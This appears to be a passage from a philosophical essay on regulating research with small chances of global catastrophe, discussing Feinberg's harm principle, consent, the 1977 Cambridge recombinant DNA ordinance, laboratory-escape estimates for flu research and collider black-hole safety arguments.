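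Lazar defends a compromise called limited aggregation. It allows rescuers to weigh many lost legs together against one life, but not many headaches, because a person would have a duty to bear a headache to save someone's life but no duty to give up her legs. If regulators applied this test directly to small risks, it would protect the public poorly. A person may well have a duty to accept a 1 in 10 million chance of dying to save a stranger's career. If so, 8 billion such chances could not together outweigh one physicist's career, just as 8 billion headaches could not outweigh a life. Lazar recognises that small permitted risks can undermine the protection of life over the long run, and he considers five ways of extending limited aggregation to risk and recommends the last.

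Judged ex post, the factory is clearly wrong because it is certain to kill 800 people, any of whom could reject a principle that let them die for other people's smaller benefits. Fried objects that this "proves too much", because the same reasoning would forbid a chickenpox vaccine or a bridge to ease traffic if either might kill somebody. A similar problem can arise with public health rules. According to *So severe and close restraint*, contractualists tend to put lives before livelihoods when they evaluate policy, and so to ignore the presumption in favour of liberty.

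The experiment is harder to judge ex post, because nobody knows whether it will have any victims. If it goes safely, nobody can complain of dying. If it goes wrong, 8 billion people have the same complaint, which on Scanlon's method is no stronger than one person's, and nobody survives to enjoy the benefits that would be weighed against it.

Ex post contractualists must therefore decide how much weight to give a complaint that will probably never arise. If they give it full weight, they forbid nearly everything, which is the paralysis problem again. Lazar thinks it absurd to give a driver's very small chance of killing someone as much weight as a certain death. If they instead discount the complaint by its probability, it has almost no weight against the experiment but full weight against the factory. They would then close the factory and allow the experiment, and judge the experiment no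 more harshly than one with the same small chance of killing a single person.

Suikkanen proposes to count both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live under. Everyone would then have some complaint about the experiment, even if it went safely. But a 1 in 10 million risk is a very small burden, and as long as contractualists compare objections in pairs, 8 billion small complaints are no stronger than one. If the experiment is worse than its effect on any single person suggests, judging it correctly requires counting the people at risk, which Feinberg's rule lets legislators do.

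### If the stakes are large enough

Counting the people at risk exposes Feinberg's rule to a serious objection. Under the rule, the graver a harm is, the less probable it has to be to justify prohibition, so a sufficiently grave harm hardly has to be probable at all. A critic could then justify prohibiting an activity just by imagining a large enough disaster, and the harm principle would no longer protect anybody's liberty.

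The Dennis case is an example from American law. In 1950, Judge Hand upheld the convictions of Communist Party leaders, and the Supreme Court adopted his reasoning the following year. According to Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia of the First Amendment, few if any Communist sympathisers were calling for imminent violence. That made it awkward to convict them under a test that required a present danger. Hand asked instead whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justified the restriction. On that test, even a small probability of a harm as grave as the overthrow of the government could justify suppressing speech.

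Defenders of liberty could reply that officials should ignore very small probabilities. Masur (2007), in *Probability Thresholds*, finds that when free speech conflicts with national security, the Supreme Court now disregards threats below a minimum probability. Masur defends this threshold because the government knows more than the courts about the threats it describes, and because judges, like other lay people, tend to overestimate unlikely but frightening dangers.

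These are good reasons to distrust officials' estimates, but they don't show that small risks are unimportant, and one of them is weaker for research. Scientists usually know more about their own experiments than the government does, so the people who want to take the risk may be the better informed. Some professions take very small risks seriously. The forum post *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* puts the risk of an airliner crashing at no more than about 1 in a million per flight, and the risk of a disaster such as a building collapse at perhaps 1 in a million per structure per year. Pilots still train for emergencies they will probably never see, and most people admire them for it.

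The word "pascalian" in the title refers to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money and promises an astronomical reward he almost certainly can't deliver. Few people would pay him. The pilot's case is different because long experience shows how often aircraft fail and how much training helps. A floor is easier to defend for a merely imagined danger than for one engineers have measured. It is a separate question whether anyone could know that an experiment's chance of disaster was 1 in 10 million rather than 1 in 10 billion.

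Limiting how much the size of a loss can count would greatly reduce the weight legislators give to imagined catastrophes, but also the weight they give to real ones. If they treated every disaster that killed more than 10 million people as if it killed exactly 10 million, the expected harm of the experiment would fall from 800 deaths to one. They would also have no more reason to prevent human extinction than to prevent a pandemic that killed 10 million people, less than 1 per cent of humanity.

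The size of the population sets a more natural limit. An accident can kill at most the 8 billion people now alive, so an experiment with less than a 1 in 8 billion chance of killing everyone has an expected toll of less than one death. Governments allow many construction projects that are more dangerous than that. So if only living people count, some probabilities are too small to justify a ban. The limit is far higher if future generations count too, but whether they do is a separate dispute. A limit on the number of victims also does not stop critics from exaggerating the probability.

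Researchers can also exploit large stakes to defend their work. If a virologist says her work has a 1 in 5 million chance of preventing a natural plague that would kill everyone, she can claim 1,600 expected lives saved, twice the number of deaths expected from the experiment. Feinberg's rule requires legislators to consider this benefit as well as the danger. If they accept remote possibilities from one side, they can't dismiss them from the other, and the debate may become a comparison of imagined disasters.

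Legislators could limit what officials may do about small probabilities or large losses instead of ignoring them. Feinberg's principle, for example, does not support a ban if a less damaging measure would be equally effective. Johnson, Ndlovu and colleagues (2024), in *Coercive public health policies need context-specific ethical justifications*, add that his presumption in favour of liberty puts the burden of proof on those who want to coerce. Before banning a virus experiment, officials would have to consider whether a weakened strain or a remote site would protect people just as well.

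A strict reading of "equally effective" gives little protection against a ban when everyone's life is at stake. Suppose better containment would cut the experiment's risk by 99 per cent. The remaining 1 in a billion chance of disaster still means eight expected deaths, so a ban would be more effective. Some risk nearly always remains, so strict officials could nearly always choose the ban. Hand's test in the Dennis case also allowed only as much interference with speech as was necessary to avoid the danger, and the defendants still went to prison.

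The requirement protects liberty better if officials must justify each additional restriction by the additional harm it prevents. They would then have to show that preventing the last eight expected deaths is worth losing the whole experiment, and they might well be unable to show this for promising vaccine research.

*Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) proposes a milder restriction than a ban, which is to put a price on a research project's estimated risk and add it to the project's cost. If each expected death were priced at 10 million dollars, the experiment would carry a charge of 8 billion dollars, and containment that removed 99 per cent of the risk would reduce the charge to 80 million. The scientists could still go ahead if their funders thought the work worth the money. But a rich government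 could afford the full 8 billion, and the people it put at risk would have no say in the decision.

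## Can people consent to a risk that falls on everyone?

A government does not obtain people's consent by paying for the danger it creates. For both Feinberg and Steigleder, valid consent can make a dangerous act permissible. If everyone on Earth agreed to an experiment, a liberal state would have little reason to stop it.

### The conditions of consent

Medicine has the most detailed rules about consent. Even a highly skilled surgeon may not operate on a competent adult without the patient's consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* lists several reasons for this rule, including autonomy, trust and protection from researchers too eager to promote science or their own careers. Consent counts only if the patient understands the operation and its risks, chooses freely, and is able to refuse.

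The fisherman understands nothing about the virus laboratory, because he has never heard of it. Explaining the experiment to him and 8 billion other people would be an enormous task, and young children could not follow the explanation. Even an expert might learn little from the explanation, since a new kind of experiment has no record of accidents.

A free choice requires an acceptable alternative. *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) describes how contractors in San Francisco sent office cleaners into rooms early in the Covid-19 pandemic without telling them that infected people had used the rooms. Some cleaners in this position kept working because they feared losing their jobs. Similar pressure could distort agreements between countries. A government with no other source of vaccines might accept the risk from a foreign laboratory in exchange for doses, and its citizens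 would have even less choice.

The power to refuse is the hardest condition to meet. A patient who refuses an operation doesn't have it, and the surgeon can still treat the next patient. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice*, calls scale one of the most prominent differences between medicine and technology, since medicine typically involves one patient at a time. The fisherman can't refuse the laboratory's risk for himself alone, because he can't move away from a pandemic as he could from a dangerous factory. His refusal would protect him only if it stopped the experiment for everybody.

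### Eight billion vetoes

If an experiment needs the consent of everyone it puts at risk, any one of them can veto it. Suppose an experiment were so popular that each of 8 billion people had only a 1 in a billion chance of refusing. If they decided independently, the probability that nobody refused would be (1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^8,000,000,000, or about 1 in 3,000. In practice many more people would refuse, out of caution or religious conviction, or because they hoped somebody would pay them to change their minds. Requiring everyone's consent would also stop a power station whose smoke crosses a border, so it brings back the paralysis problem.

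Hansson argues that the medical model of informed consent does not transfer to decisions that affect groups, such as those in engineering and land use planning. Planners often can't say exactly who will be affected, and they can't realistically give each person a veto. A worldwide risk affects everyone, so the group is easy to identify, at least among people now alive, but giving each of them a veto is as impractical as it could be.

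Hansson's most important objection is that informed consent only lets people accept or refuse a finished proposal. That suits a patient deciding on an operation the surgeon has planned, but people exposed to a public risk may want to change the plan, for example by moving the laboratory to an island. He allows that informed consent may still suit a company's dealings with individual employees, such as a virologist who accepts the hazards of her job.

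### What people would accept

Doctors treat an unconscious accident victim on the assumption that he would agree if he could. Some philosophers justify public risks similarly, by appealing to hypothetical consent, the agreement people would give under stated conditions. Scanlon's test of reasonable rejection is closely related. In a passage quoted in the forum post *Risks and impositions*, he considers a principle that allows risky projects if the people running them take a certain level of care. Someone seriously injured despite the precautions has an obvious reason to reject this principle, but the people who benefit from such projects may have good reason to reject a stricter one.

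The comparison with the accident victim is weak, because doctors assume his consent only while he can't answer. The fisherman can answer, and he might say no. A defender of the experiment could reply that the fisherman would say yes if he were well informed and reasonable. But then the experiment is justified because the risk is reasonable, and his imagined agreement adds nothing. His imagined answer also depends, as it does for contractualists, on what we assume he knows, such as whether his country will ever receive the vaccine.

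Hypothetical consent does give a clear answer when a safer experiment would produce the same knowledge just as quickly and cheaply. Nobody at risk would then have any reason to accept the more dangerous one.

Reciprocity depends on what people actually do and receive. Hansson's fair exchange of risks, such as the one between drivers, is a version of reciprocity. The legal scholar George Fletcher used another version to explain tort liability.

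Suppose two countries each run a virus laboratory and share the resulting vaccines. Neither has much reason to complain about the other, but a third country that has no laboratory and gets no vaccines has a strong complaint against both. If fairness depended only on exchanging risks, the third country could make the situation fair by building a dangerous laboratory of its own, which would leave everybody less safe. Maheshwari and Nyholm give the simpler example of two drunk drivers who wrong each other even though they impose equal risks.

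Sharing the benefits is therefore the more important part of reciprocity, and the laboratory's owners could do it by promising vaccines to every country they endanger. This would answer the fisherman's complaint that he gets nothing in return. But it would not mean he had consented to the risk, because giving someone a benefit he did not ask for does not create a right to endanger him.

### The Cambridge vote

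When people can't all agree, they usually decide by voting. In a statement included in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977), a critic of genetic research argued that the whole public ran the major risks and so "the decision to proceed must be a public one". The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had already made such a decision by then.

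Biologists had learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared this might create a dangerous new germ. Harvard University planned a laboratory for this work at P3, the second highest of four levels of physical containment. According to The Harvard Crimson's *The Inevitability of Discovery*, only the university's scientists and administrators had taken part in that decision until a few weeks before the city of Cambridge intervened.

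The city council opened public hearings in June 1976. On the fiftieth anniversary, the local news site Cambridge Day recalled that when questioners asked whether the risk was zero, the scientists answered in terms of probability, which lay people did not like. Protesters outside carried signs reading "No Recombination Without Representation". In July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that required P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It later extended the moratorium by three months, then by another 30 days.

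The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. In his letter to the council, Sullivan (1976) explained why he had rejected a panel of scientists. Scientists were divided about the hazards, so he thought it would be extremely difficult to find knowledgeable ones without preconceived views. He also saw a problem with scientists controlling experiments in which they had an interest. He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral members because he expected the two camps to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members.

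Sullivan chose nine residents for the board, including a former mayor, a structural engineer, a nun who worked for a hospital, a public health nurse and an infectious disease doctor. The board could question the universities' safety committees, ask for laboratory plans and, with Sullivan's approval, hire consultants. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, the board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours.

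The board unanimously recommended allowing P3 research under the guidelines of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funds much American medical research, with some additional safeguards. The most important required P3 experiments to use bacteria at least as weakened as the grade called EK2, which rarely survive outside a laboratory. The Harvard biochemist Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, thought the board's rules would be safe even for P4 experiments. Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually* that George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, praised the board's "sober judgement".

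On 7 February 1977, after rejecting Mayor Alfred Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban, the council voted 9–0 to put the recommendations into law. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required laboratories to train their staff, test the altered organisms for resistance to common antibiotics and try to detect any that survived in workers' bodies. A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee would review every proposal and inspect the sites. The ordinance banned experiments that needed stricter containment than P3 and EK2 together. Violators could be fined $200 a day, which a university could easily pay, but the health commissioner could also close the laboratory.

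This process provided much of what Hansson thinks consent leaves out. The residents changed the proposal instead of just accepting or refusing it, and the mayor, who had wanted to stop the research, voted for the result. A Cambridge resident who still objected had not consented, but she could speak at the hearings and vote against the councillors at the next election. That protection is weaker for an irreversible risk than for most other public decisions, because a new council that repealed the ordinance could not recall a germ that had already escaped.

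Cambridge Day reports that recombinant DNA research has caused no known public health crisis anywhere since then. The board could not have known that in 1977, so its decision is better judged by the evidence it heard and the precautions it added.

### People who had no vote

Sullivan asked the board to consider effects on public health "within the City", so nobody on it was responsible for considering the neighbouring town of Belmont, let alone another continent. Even councillors who supported the research saw the limits of a city's authority. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* quotes one of them, Barbara Ackerman, as saying that scientists who couldn't work in their laboratories would "do it in their basements in Belmont". A ban in Cambridge might have left its residents exposed to the same germs from a few miles away.

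The council could restrict Harvard's research because it had authority over Harvard, but that authority does not explain why it could permit research that endangered people elsewhere. The fisherman has no complaint about the ordinance's restrictions, since they make him safer too, but he can object to the permission because he could not vote for the councillors or speak at their hearings, and they had no duty to consider him.

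A defender of national decisions might again appeal to reciprocity, because the fisherman's own government is equally free to permit similar research. This argument fails if his country can't afford a laboratory or a share of the benefits. An international body could represent him better, though his government might not have been elected, and the body would need a voting rule. Requiring unanimity would give a veto to each of nearly 200 countries instead of 8 billion people, while majority voting would let some countries expose others against their will.

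Maheshwari and Nyholm explain why it matters that the fisherman has no say, even if nothing ever escapes. They draw on republican political philosophy, particularly Philip Pettit's view that people are unfree when someone else has unchecked power to interfere in their choices. An enslaved man whose kind master lets him do as he likes is still unfree, because the master could change his mind at any time. Domination is this power to interfere at will and with impunity.

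One of Maheshwari and Nyholm's examples is the testing of self-driving cars in Chandler, Arizona. The companies had chosen a state with lax rules, and no law required anyone to consult the residents. Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that the residents' safety depended on the companies' will, and that this dependence wronged even the residents whom no car hit. A virus laboratory that answers to nobody has the same kind of power over the fisherman, and if it answers only to its own government, he depends on that government instead.

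This account also explains what is missing when a rich government pays the full price of a dangerous experiment. Maheshwari and Nyholm point out that people may remain dominated after being compensated, because the payment doesn't change the other party's power. They favour institutions that check that power and let the people at risk take part in the decision, contest it, and hold the decision-makers to account. This condition is less demanding than consent, since people can take part in a decision that goes against them.

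Critics can object that the account covers too much. Someone who throws a frisbee in a park puts strangers at slight risk without asking them, and every driver depends to some extent on the will of other drivers. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that domination is always a reason against imposing a risk, but that other considerations, such as the benefits of driving, often outweigh it. This reply avoids ruling out everyday activities, but it brings back the weighing of harms and benefits, with domination as an added consideration that counts most heavily against researchers whom nobody supervises.

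The account also can't be the whole explanation, because it leaves out children. Pettit's theory concerns relations between adults, and Maheshwari and Nyholm accept that endangering children may be wrong for some other reason. A pandemic would endanger the fisherman's children as much as the fisherman.

### The protections of a research subject

Sullivan's worry about scientists judging their own work still applies. *The Increasing Global Biosecurity Threat* (Blog of the APA, 2025) says that decisions about dangerous biological studies are usually left mainly to the researchers who conduct them, whose livelihoods may depend on the work. Researchers who test a drug on volunteers have much less freedom. *The ethics of biosafety considerations in gain-of-function research* (Evans, Lipsitch and Levinson, 2015) argues that some of the principles protecting those volunteers should also protect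 the public from research that could start a pandemic.

Their subject is gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, and in particular experiments that create influenza strains likely to be both virulent and transmissible in humans. Such a study may have no human subjects, in which case the ordinary rules for human experiments do not apply. Ethicists have treated laboratory accidents mainly as a matter of workers' health. Yet a volunteer in a drug trial has chosen to take part and can usually withdraw, while a person who catches an escaped virus did not choose the risk and cannot withdraw from it, so it would be unfair to give the volunteer more protection.

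Evans, Lipsitch and Levinson take their requirements from the Nuremberg Code, which American judges set out in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors for experiments on prisoners. Under the Code, an experiment should produce "fruitful results for the good of society, unprocurable by other methods", and its risks should be proportionate to its humanitarian benefit. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), Lipsitch and Galvani had applied the same test and concluded that even a moderately sized research programme would pose substantial risks to human life.

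The words "unprocurable by other methods" make the test much stricter than a simple comparison of benefits and harms. According to *Gain-of-Function Research*, Lipsitch and his co-authors want to judge each study by its marginal benefit, which is the benefit it adds beyond that of safer approaches. An experiment expected to save 1,000 lives and cause 800 deaths passes the simple comparison. But if a study of a weakened strain would save 900 lives and cause eight deaths, the dangerous experiment would save only 100 more lives and cause 792 more deaths, so it fails the stricter test. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites a narrower rule from the World Health Organization, under which researchers must choose the less risky method when the benefits are equal. That rule would not settle this example, because the safer study saves fewer lives.

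Researchers can meet these requirements without asking billions of people for permission, so the requirements do not replace consent, the first principle of the Nuremberg Code. They also do not ensure a fair distribution of risk. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* notes that the Code contains no specific obligations of justice. An experiment could therefore be necessary and proportionate even if all its benefits went to one country and most of its risks to others. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* records that, at a 2014 workshop of the US National Academy of Sciences, the microbiologist David Relman listed the global distribution of risks and benefits among the considerations for assessing such research.

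### Research that saves lives

Defenders of research have a strong argument that requiring universal consent would also block work that saves lives. Within a few years of the Cambridge vote, for example, biologists had used recombinant DNA to make human insulin and human growth hormone. *The Biology Business* lists both among the technology's early products. If one frightened resident could have stopped the research everywhere, patients would have lost these treatments without having any say. A universal veto would itself be a form of domination, since one person could deny medicine to millions at will and with impunity.

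Someone who insists on consent could answer that refusing to accept a risk is different from harming the sick. A surgeon may not take a healthy man's kidney without his consent, even to save a dying patient. But losing a kidney is a serious and certain injury, whereas a well-contained experiment may add very little to anyone's chance of dying. Mill thought society could sometimes compel people to help save a life, so he could hardly give each person an absolute right to refuse a tiny risk from research that would save many lives.

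The reply defeats the universal veto, but it doesn't show that researchers have the right to decide for themselves. Cambridge delayed the more hazardous experiments for seven months and then allowed most of them. If a treatment would save 1,000 lives a year, nearly 600 people would die because of a seven-month delay, and during an epidemic the loss could be far greater. A government can reduce such losses by agreeing on the rules and setting up the reviewing body before an emergency. The committee that Cambridge created in 1977 still exists, and it can judge a new proposal without another seven-month moratorium.

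## What if nobody can say how likely the catastrophe is?

Scientists gave Cambridge conflicting advice about recombinant DNA partly because nobody could measure its dangers. Feinberg tells legislators to weigh a harm's gravity against its probability, but they can't do that if nobody knows the probability. In *The Recombinant DNA Debate*, the philosopher Stephen Stich (1978) accepted that some decisions could not wait for the facts and examined the arguments people were using in the meantime.

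### The doomsday argument

Some opponents of the research wanted a total ban, and Stich calls their reasoning the "doomsday scenario" argument. They argued that even a low-risk experiment might turn *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, into a deadly germ against which people have no natural defence. Nobody can show that the probability of this is zero, they said, and such a germ could destroy society or even the human species, so no research that might produce it is worth the risk. Stich quotes a trade union spokesman who said that if the disaster had even the smallest possibility of happening, "we must assume it will occur".

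Stich agrees that a catastrophe is possible but calls the argument a sophistry. It depends on the principle that society should prohibit everything that might cause such a catastrophe, and that principle would end almost all scientific research and much else. The next compound a chemist makes could be a carcinogen that nobody can contain. A plant breeder could accidentally produce a weed that ruins the world's grain harvest ten years later.

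He also compares the argument to one by the seventeenth-century French philosopher Blaise Pascal, who argued that people should believe in God even if God probably doesn't exist, because unbelievers risk an eternity in hell. Stich replies that there might instead be a jealous non-Christian God who damns only Christians. In the same way, giving up the research might lead to disaster. A change in the climate could threaten a catastrophic famine, and people might be able to prevent it only if they already knew how to alter crops quickly.

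The mere possibility of a catastrophe can't justify a ban, because a ban could also lead to one. But Stich's parallel does not show that the two catastrophes are equally likely, or that a ban would leave people with no other way to save the harvest, so somebody still has to estimate the risks on both sides.

### Assurance before permission

Stich takes seriously a more moderate assurance principle, under which society should stop an activity unless people know "with considerable assurance" that it is very unlikely to lead to disaster. It lets researchers take a small risk that they understand, but not one that nobody has been able to measure. George Wald, who opposed the research in Cambridge, had warned that moving genes between very different kinds of organism would create new, self-perpetuating and therefore permanent forms of life. Stich thinks this warning makes most sense if Wald was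 relying on the assurance principle. Stich calls the principle conservative and finds it odd that it ignores the activity's benefits.

When nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is, whether the experiment goes ahead depends on who has the burden of proof, however dangerous the experiment really is. Edwards's version of the harm principle allows a ban only if it will probably prevent harm. Officials can't show this without knowing the probability, so the experiment goes ahead. The assurance principle puts the burden on the researchers instead. They can't show that disaster is unlikely, so the experiment stops.

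Stich was fairly optimistic that scientists could reduce this ignorance. For recombinant DNA to cause an epidemic, researchers would have to make a dangerous bacterium, and it would have to escape, survive in nature, and compete successfully with wild microbes. The probability of an epidemic is the product of the probabilities of these four steps, and scientists could estimate two of them, escape and survival, with fairly ordinary tests.

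Suppose the chance of escape is found to be 1 in 1,000, and the chance that an escaped strain would survive is found to be 1 in 100. The probability of an epidemic would then be at most 1 in 100,000, even if the strain were certain to be dangerous and to outcompete its wild relatives. Where experts disagree about those last two probabilities, Stich would use the highest estimate that a responsible expert gives for each. If both estimates were 1 in 10, the worst-case probability of an epidemic would be 1 in 10 million. If the benefits outweighed the risk at that figure, they would also outweigh it at any lower one, so the experts would not have to settle their disagreement.

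The multiplication is valid only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. A strain tough enough to survive the disinfectant in a laboratory drain may also be unusually likely to survive in a river. Multiplying the results of two separate tests would then make an epidemic look less likely than it is. The method also covers only the routes to disaster that somebody has listed, and Stich acknowledges that many people were worried about consequences nobody had thought of.

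### Worse off than what?

Many people believe that the duty not to harm others is stronger than the duty to help them. In Stich's example, a man's neighbour owes a bookmaker $5,000 and will be shot if he doesn't pay. The man has no strong obligation to pay the debt for him. But if the bookmaker threatens to blow up the man's $5,000 car unless the man shoots the neighbour, the man must refuse and lose the car. Some people would likewise give the deaths that research causes more weight than the deaths it prevents.

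Stich thinks this is often right but doesn't work for recombinant DNA research. To harm someone is, roughly, to make him worse off than he would have been in the normal course of events, and it isn't clear what the normal course is here. If research normally continues, a ban harms the patients the research would have saved. If research normally doesn't take place, a ban harms none of those patients, while allowing the research harms the people who die in an accident.

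Stich's objection is a problem for the harm principle too, because the principle relies on the same idea of harm. Feinberg's requirement that a harm must wrong its victim partly answers it. A virologist who retires early wrongs nobody, even if she would have discovered a cure, whereas one who carelessly releases a virus wrongs the people it infects. But a government that forces a virologist to stop is coercing her, so under the harm principle it must justify the ban whether or not the ban harms patients. The treatment those patients would lose is a reason against the ban on either baseline. The objection is more damaging to a rule that counts each harm as, say, ten times as important as each benefit, because the choice of baseline then decides which deaths officials multiply by ten.

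### Two estimates 40 million times apart

The debate over influenza research shows that a chain of probabilities can settle little. Ron Fouchier's laboratory at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which virologists use as a partial model for people. In 2014 the US government paused funding for such work, and participants in the debate tried to calculate the chance that a virus would escape from a laboratory.

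Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, used American records from 2004 to 2010, when workers in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second highest level, caught four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years. That is about 0.2 per cent per laboratory per year. Models gave a 5 to 60 per cent chance that one infection with a transmissible flu would spread worldwide. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance that a laboratory will start a pandemic in a given year.

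They assumed that the pandemic would infect 24 to 38 per cent of 7 billion people and kill 1 to 60 per cent of those infected, which comes to between about 17 million and 1.6 billion deaths. The expected harm is therefore between 1,700 and 1.6 million deaths for each year that one laboratory does this work. The editorial first gave the range of pandemic deaths as 2 million to 1.4 billion, which an erratum later corrected.

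*The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) uses the same four infections but considers ten laboratories working for ten years. The chance of at least one escape is then 1 − (1 − 0.002)^100, or 18 per cent. The paper puts the chance that an infected worker would start a pandemic at 1 to 30 per cent, which makes the overall risk about 0.2 to 5 per cent. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* counts 14 laboratories doing this kind of work in 2017, so ten was not too high an assumption.

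Their worst case is much higher, a 27 per cent chance of a pandemic. It uses an escape rate of 2.4 per cent a year, which they derived from the US government's first risk assessment for a planned animal disease laboratory in Kansas. That assessment put the chance of a foot-and-mouth infection from a release at about 70 per cent over 50 years. The government later lowered the figure to 0.11 per cent, but a National Research Council committee objected that the new calculation relied on "overly optimistic and unsupported estimates of human error rates". An escape rate for a livestock disease in a different kind of building is weak evidence about flu research, so the 27 per cent figure deserves less confidence than the lower range.

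Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, calculated the risk for his laboratory, where ten people had access to the virus. He concluded that an infection would occur less than once in a million years, and an infection that spread to someone else less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, disputed nearly every step of his calculation.

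| Fouchier's step | Reduction in risk | Objection by Lipsitch and Inglesby |
|---|---|---|
| Counting only infections with viruses, per worker | 14-fold | A short record without infections fits a much higher rate |
| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10-fold | The figure is arbitrary |
| Vaccinating staff | 3-fold | The accident record already includes many vaccinated workers |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5-fold | The record already reflects prompt treatment too |
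| Less virus shed by treated workers | 100-fold | Probably 5- to 8-fold, if someone notices in time |
| Quarantine | 100-fold | No data support the figure, and quarantine requires detection |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | 2-fold | The experiments were meant to show how flu might spread in people |

Together these steps reduce the risk about 40-million-fold. The infection data explain little of the gap. Fouchier points out that none of the recorded infections involved a virus, but when no events have been observed, a common statistical rule sets the upper limit on the rate at three divided by the number of observations. Here that is 3 in 2,044, or 0.15 per cent a year, almost the same as the rate Lipsitch and Inglesby used.

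Most of the gap comes from assuming that each safeguard would work even if the others failed. Antiviral drugs and quarantine together lower Fouchier's figure 500-fold, but both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. Merler, Ajelli and colleagues (2013), in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, simulated laboratory escapes, and Klotz and Sylvester quote their finding of a 5 to 15 per cent chance that nobody would detect one. If one exposure in ten goes unnoticed, the drugs and quarantine together can't reduce the risk more than about tenfold, even if they always work on the other nine. A laboratory's own precautions may also be irrelevant. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff took dangerous material out of containment because they wrongly believed it was harmless.

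Fouchier's figure is therefore far too low to rely on, but his critics' figure may not be accurate either. Their accident rate comes from work on other germs, often in less protected laboratories, and they presented the calculation as an illustration for others to modify. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, a later and much more detailed analysis by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific put the yearly chance of a pandemic from an accident in all such American research at between 0.002 and 0.1 per cent, still a fiftyfold range.

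A regulator who applied Feinberg's rule would reach opposite conclusions depending on which estimate she believed. Fouchier's probability, combined with the highest death toll, gives an expected harm of about one death every 20 years, which almost any useful experiment could justify. Few experiments could justify an expected 1,700 deaths a year, let alone 1.6 million. Stich's advice to use the highest responsible estimate does not help, because the two sides disagree about which estimates are responsible.

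The regulator can at least insist that both sides use the same assumptions to estimate harms and benefits. Fouchier argues that his viruses would probably spread less well and be less deadly in people than in ferrets. Lipsitch and Inglesby reply that the mutations would then also be a poor guide to which wild viruses threaten people, and finding mutations that could serve as a guide was a main purpose of the research. If only a quarter of the laboratory strains were dangerous to humans, the risk would fall by three quarters, but three quarters of the wild viruses that health officials singled out by these mutations would be the wrong ones to watch.

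### Colliders and changing arguments

Virologists at least have a record of accidents. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* lists 70 reported leaks between 1901 and 2024, 56 of which led to cases in the community. No collider has caused a catastrophe, so assessments of collider safety depend entirely on theory. The law professor Eric Johnson, in *Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts* (2021), describes how the theory changed for the Large Hadron Collider, which the European laboratory CERN built near Geneva.

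In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future would have enough energy to make a black hole. Two years later, two teams showed that the Large Hadron Collider could make one if space has extra dimensions. A CERN group answered in 2003 that any such black hole would evaporate almost instantly by giving off Hawking radiation, which Stephen Hawking had predicted but nobody had observed. William Unruh, a pioneer of the theory behind this radiation, then helped cast doubt on it.

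In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano made a safety case that did not depend on Hawking radiation. In some versions of the theory, a black hole inside the Earth would take billions of years to become dangerous. In others it would grow faster, perhaps consuming the planet in 300,000 years. For the faster versions, they relied on cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have long been striking stars at very high energies. If such collisions could make dangerous black holes, dense stars called white dwarfs would have trapped some and been destroyed, but astronomers can still see old white dwarfs.

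The last argument is the strongest, because it relies on something astronomers have observed. But Johnson notes that CERN's own physicists did much of the safety work, and that about half the world's particle physicists use its facilities. John Ellis, who worked on one of CERN's safety reports, told a magazine that such reviews were "a foregone conclusion". This makes the lack of objections from other physicists less reassuring, though it doesn't make the white dwarf argument wrong.

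### When the argument might be wrong

Johnson reports that Mangano once mentioned a probability below 1 in 10^40, the chance that a particular white dwarf would have survived if dangerous black holes were possible. A figure that small is hard to take at face value. The philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explain why in *Probing the Improbable*, which Johnson discusses. An expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is really giving its probability on the assumption that the calculation is sound. To get the overall probability, we have to include the possibility that it is not:

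P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose physicists calculate a 1 in a billion chance of disaster, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument contains a serious mistake, in which case the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000. The possibility of a mistake then adds a 1 in 10 million chance of disaster, a hundred times larger than the physicists' figure. With 8 billion people at risk, that raises the expected harm from eight deaths to about 800. Even if a more elaborate version of the same calculation gave 1 in 10^40, the total would still be about 1 in 10 million. With a second, independent argument that was equally reliable, the chance that both were flawed would be only 1 in a million, and the total would fall back to about 1 in a billion.

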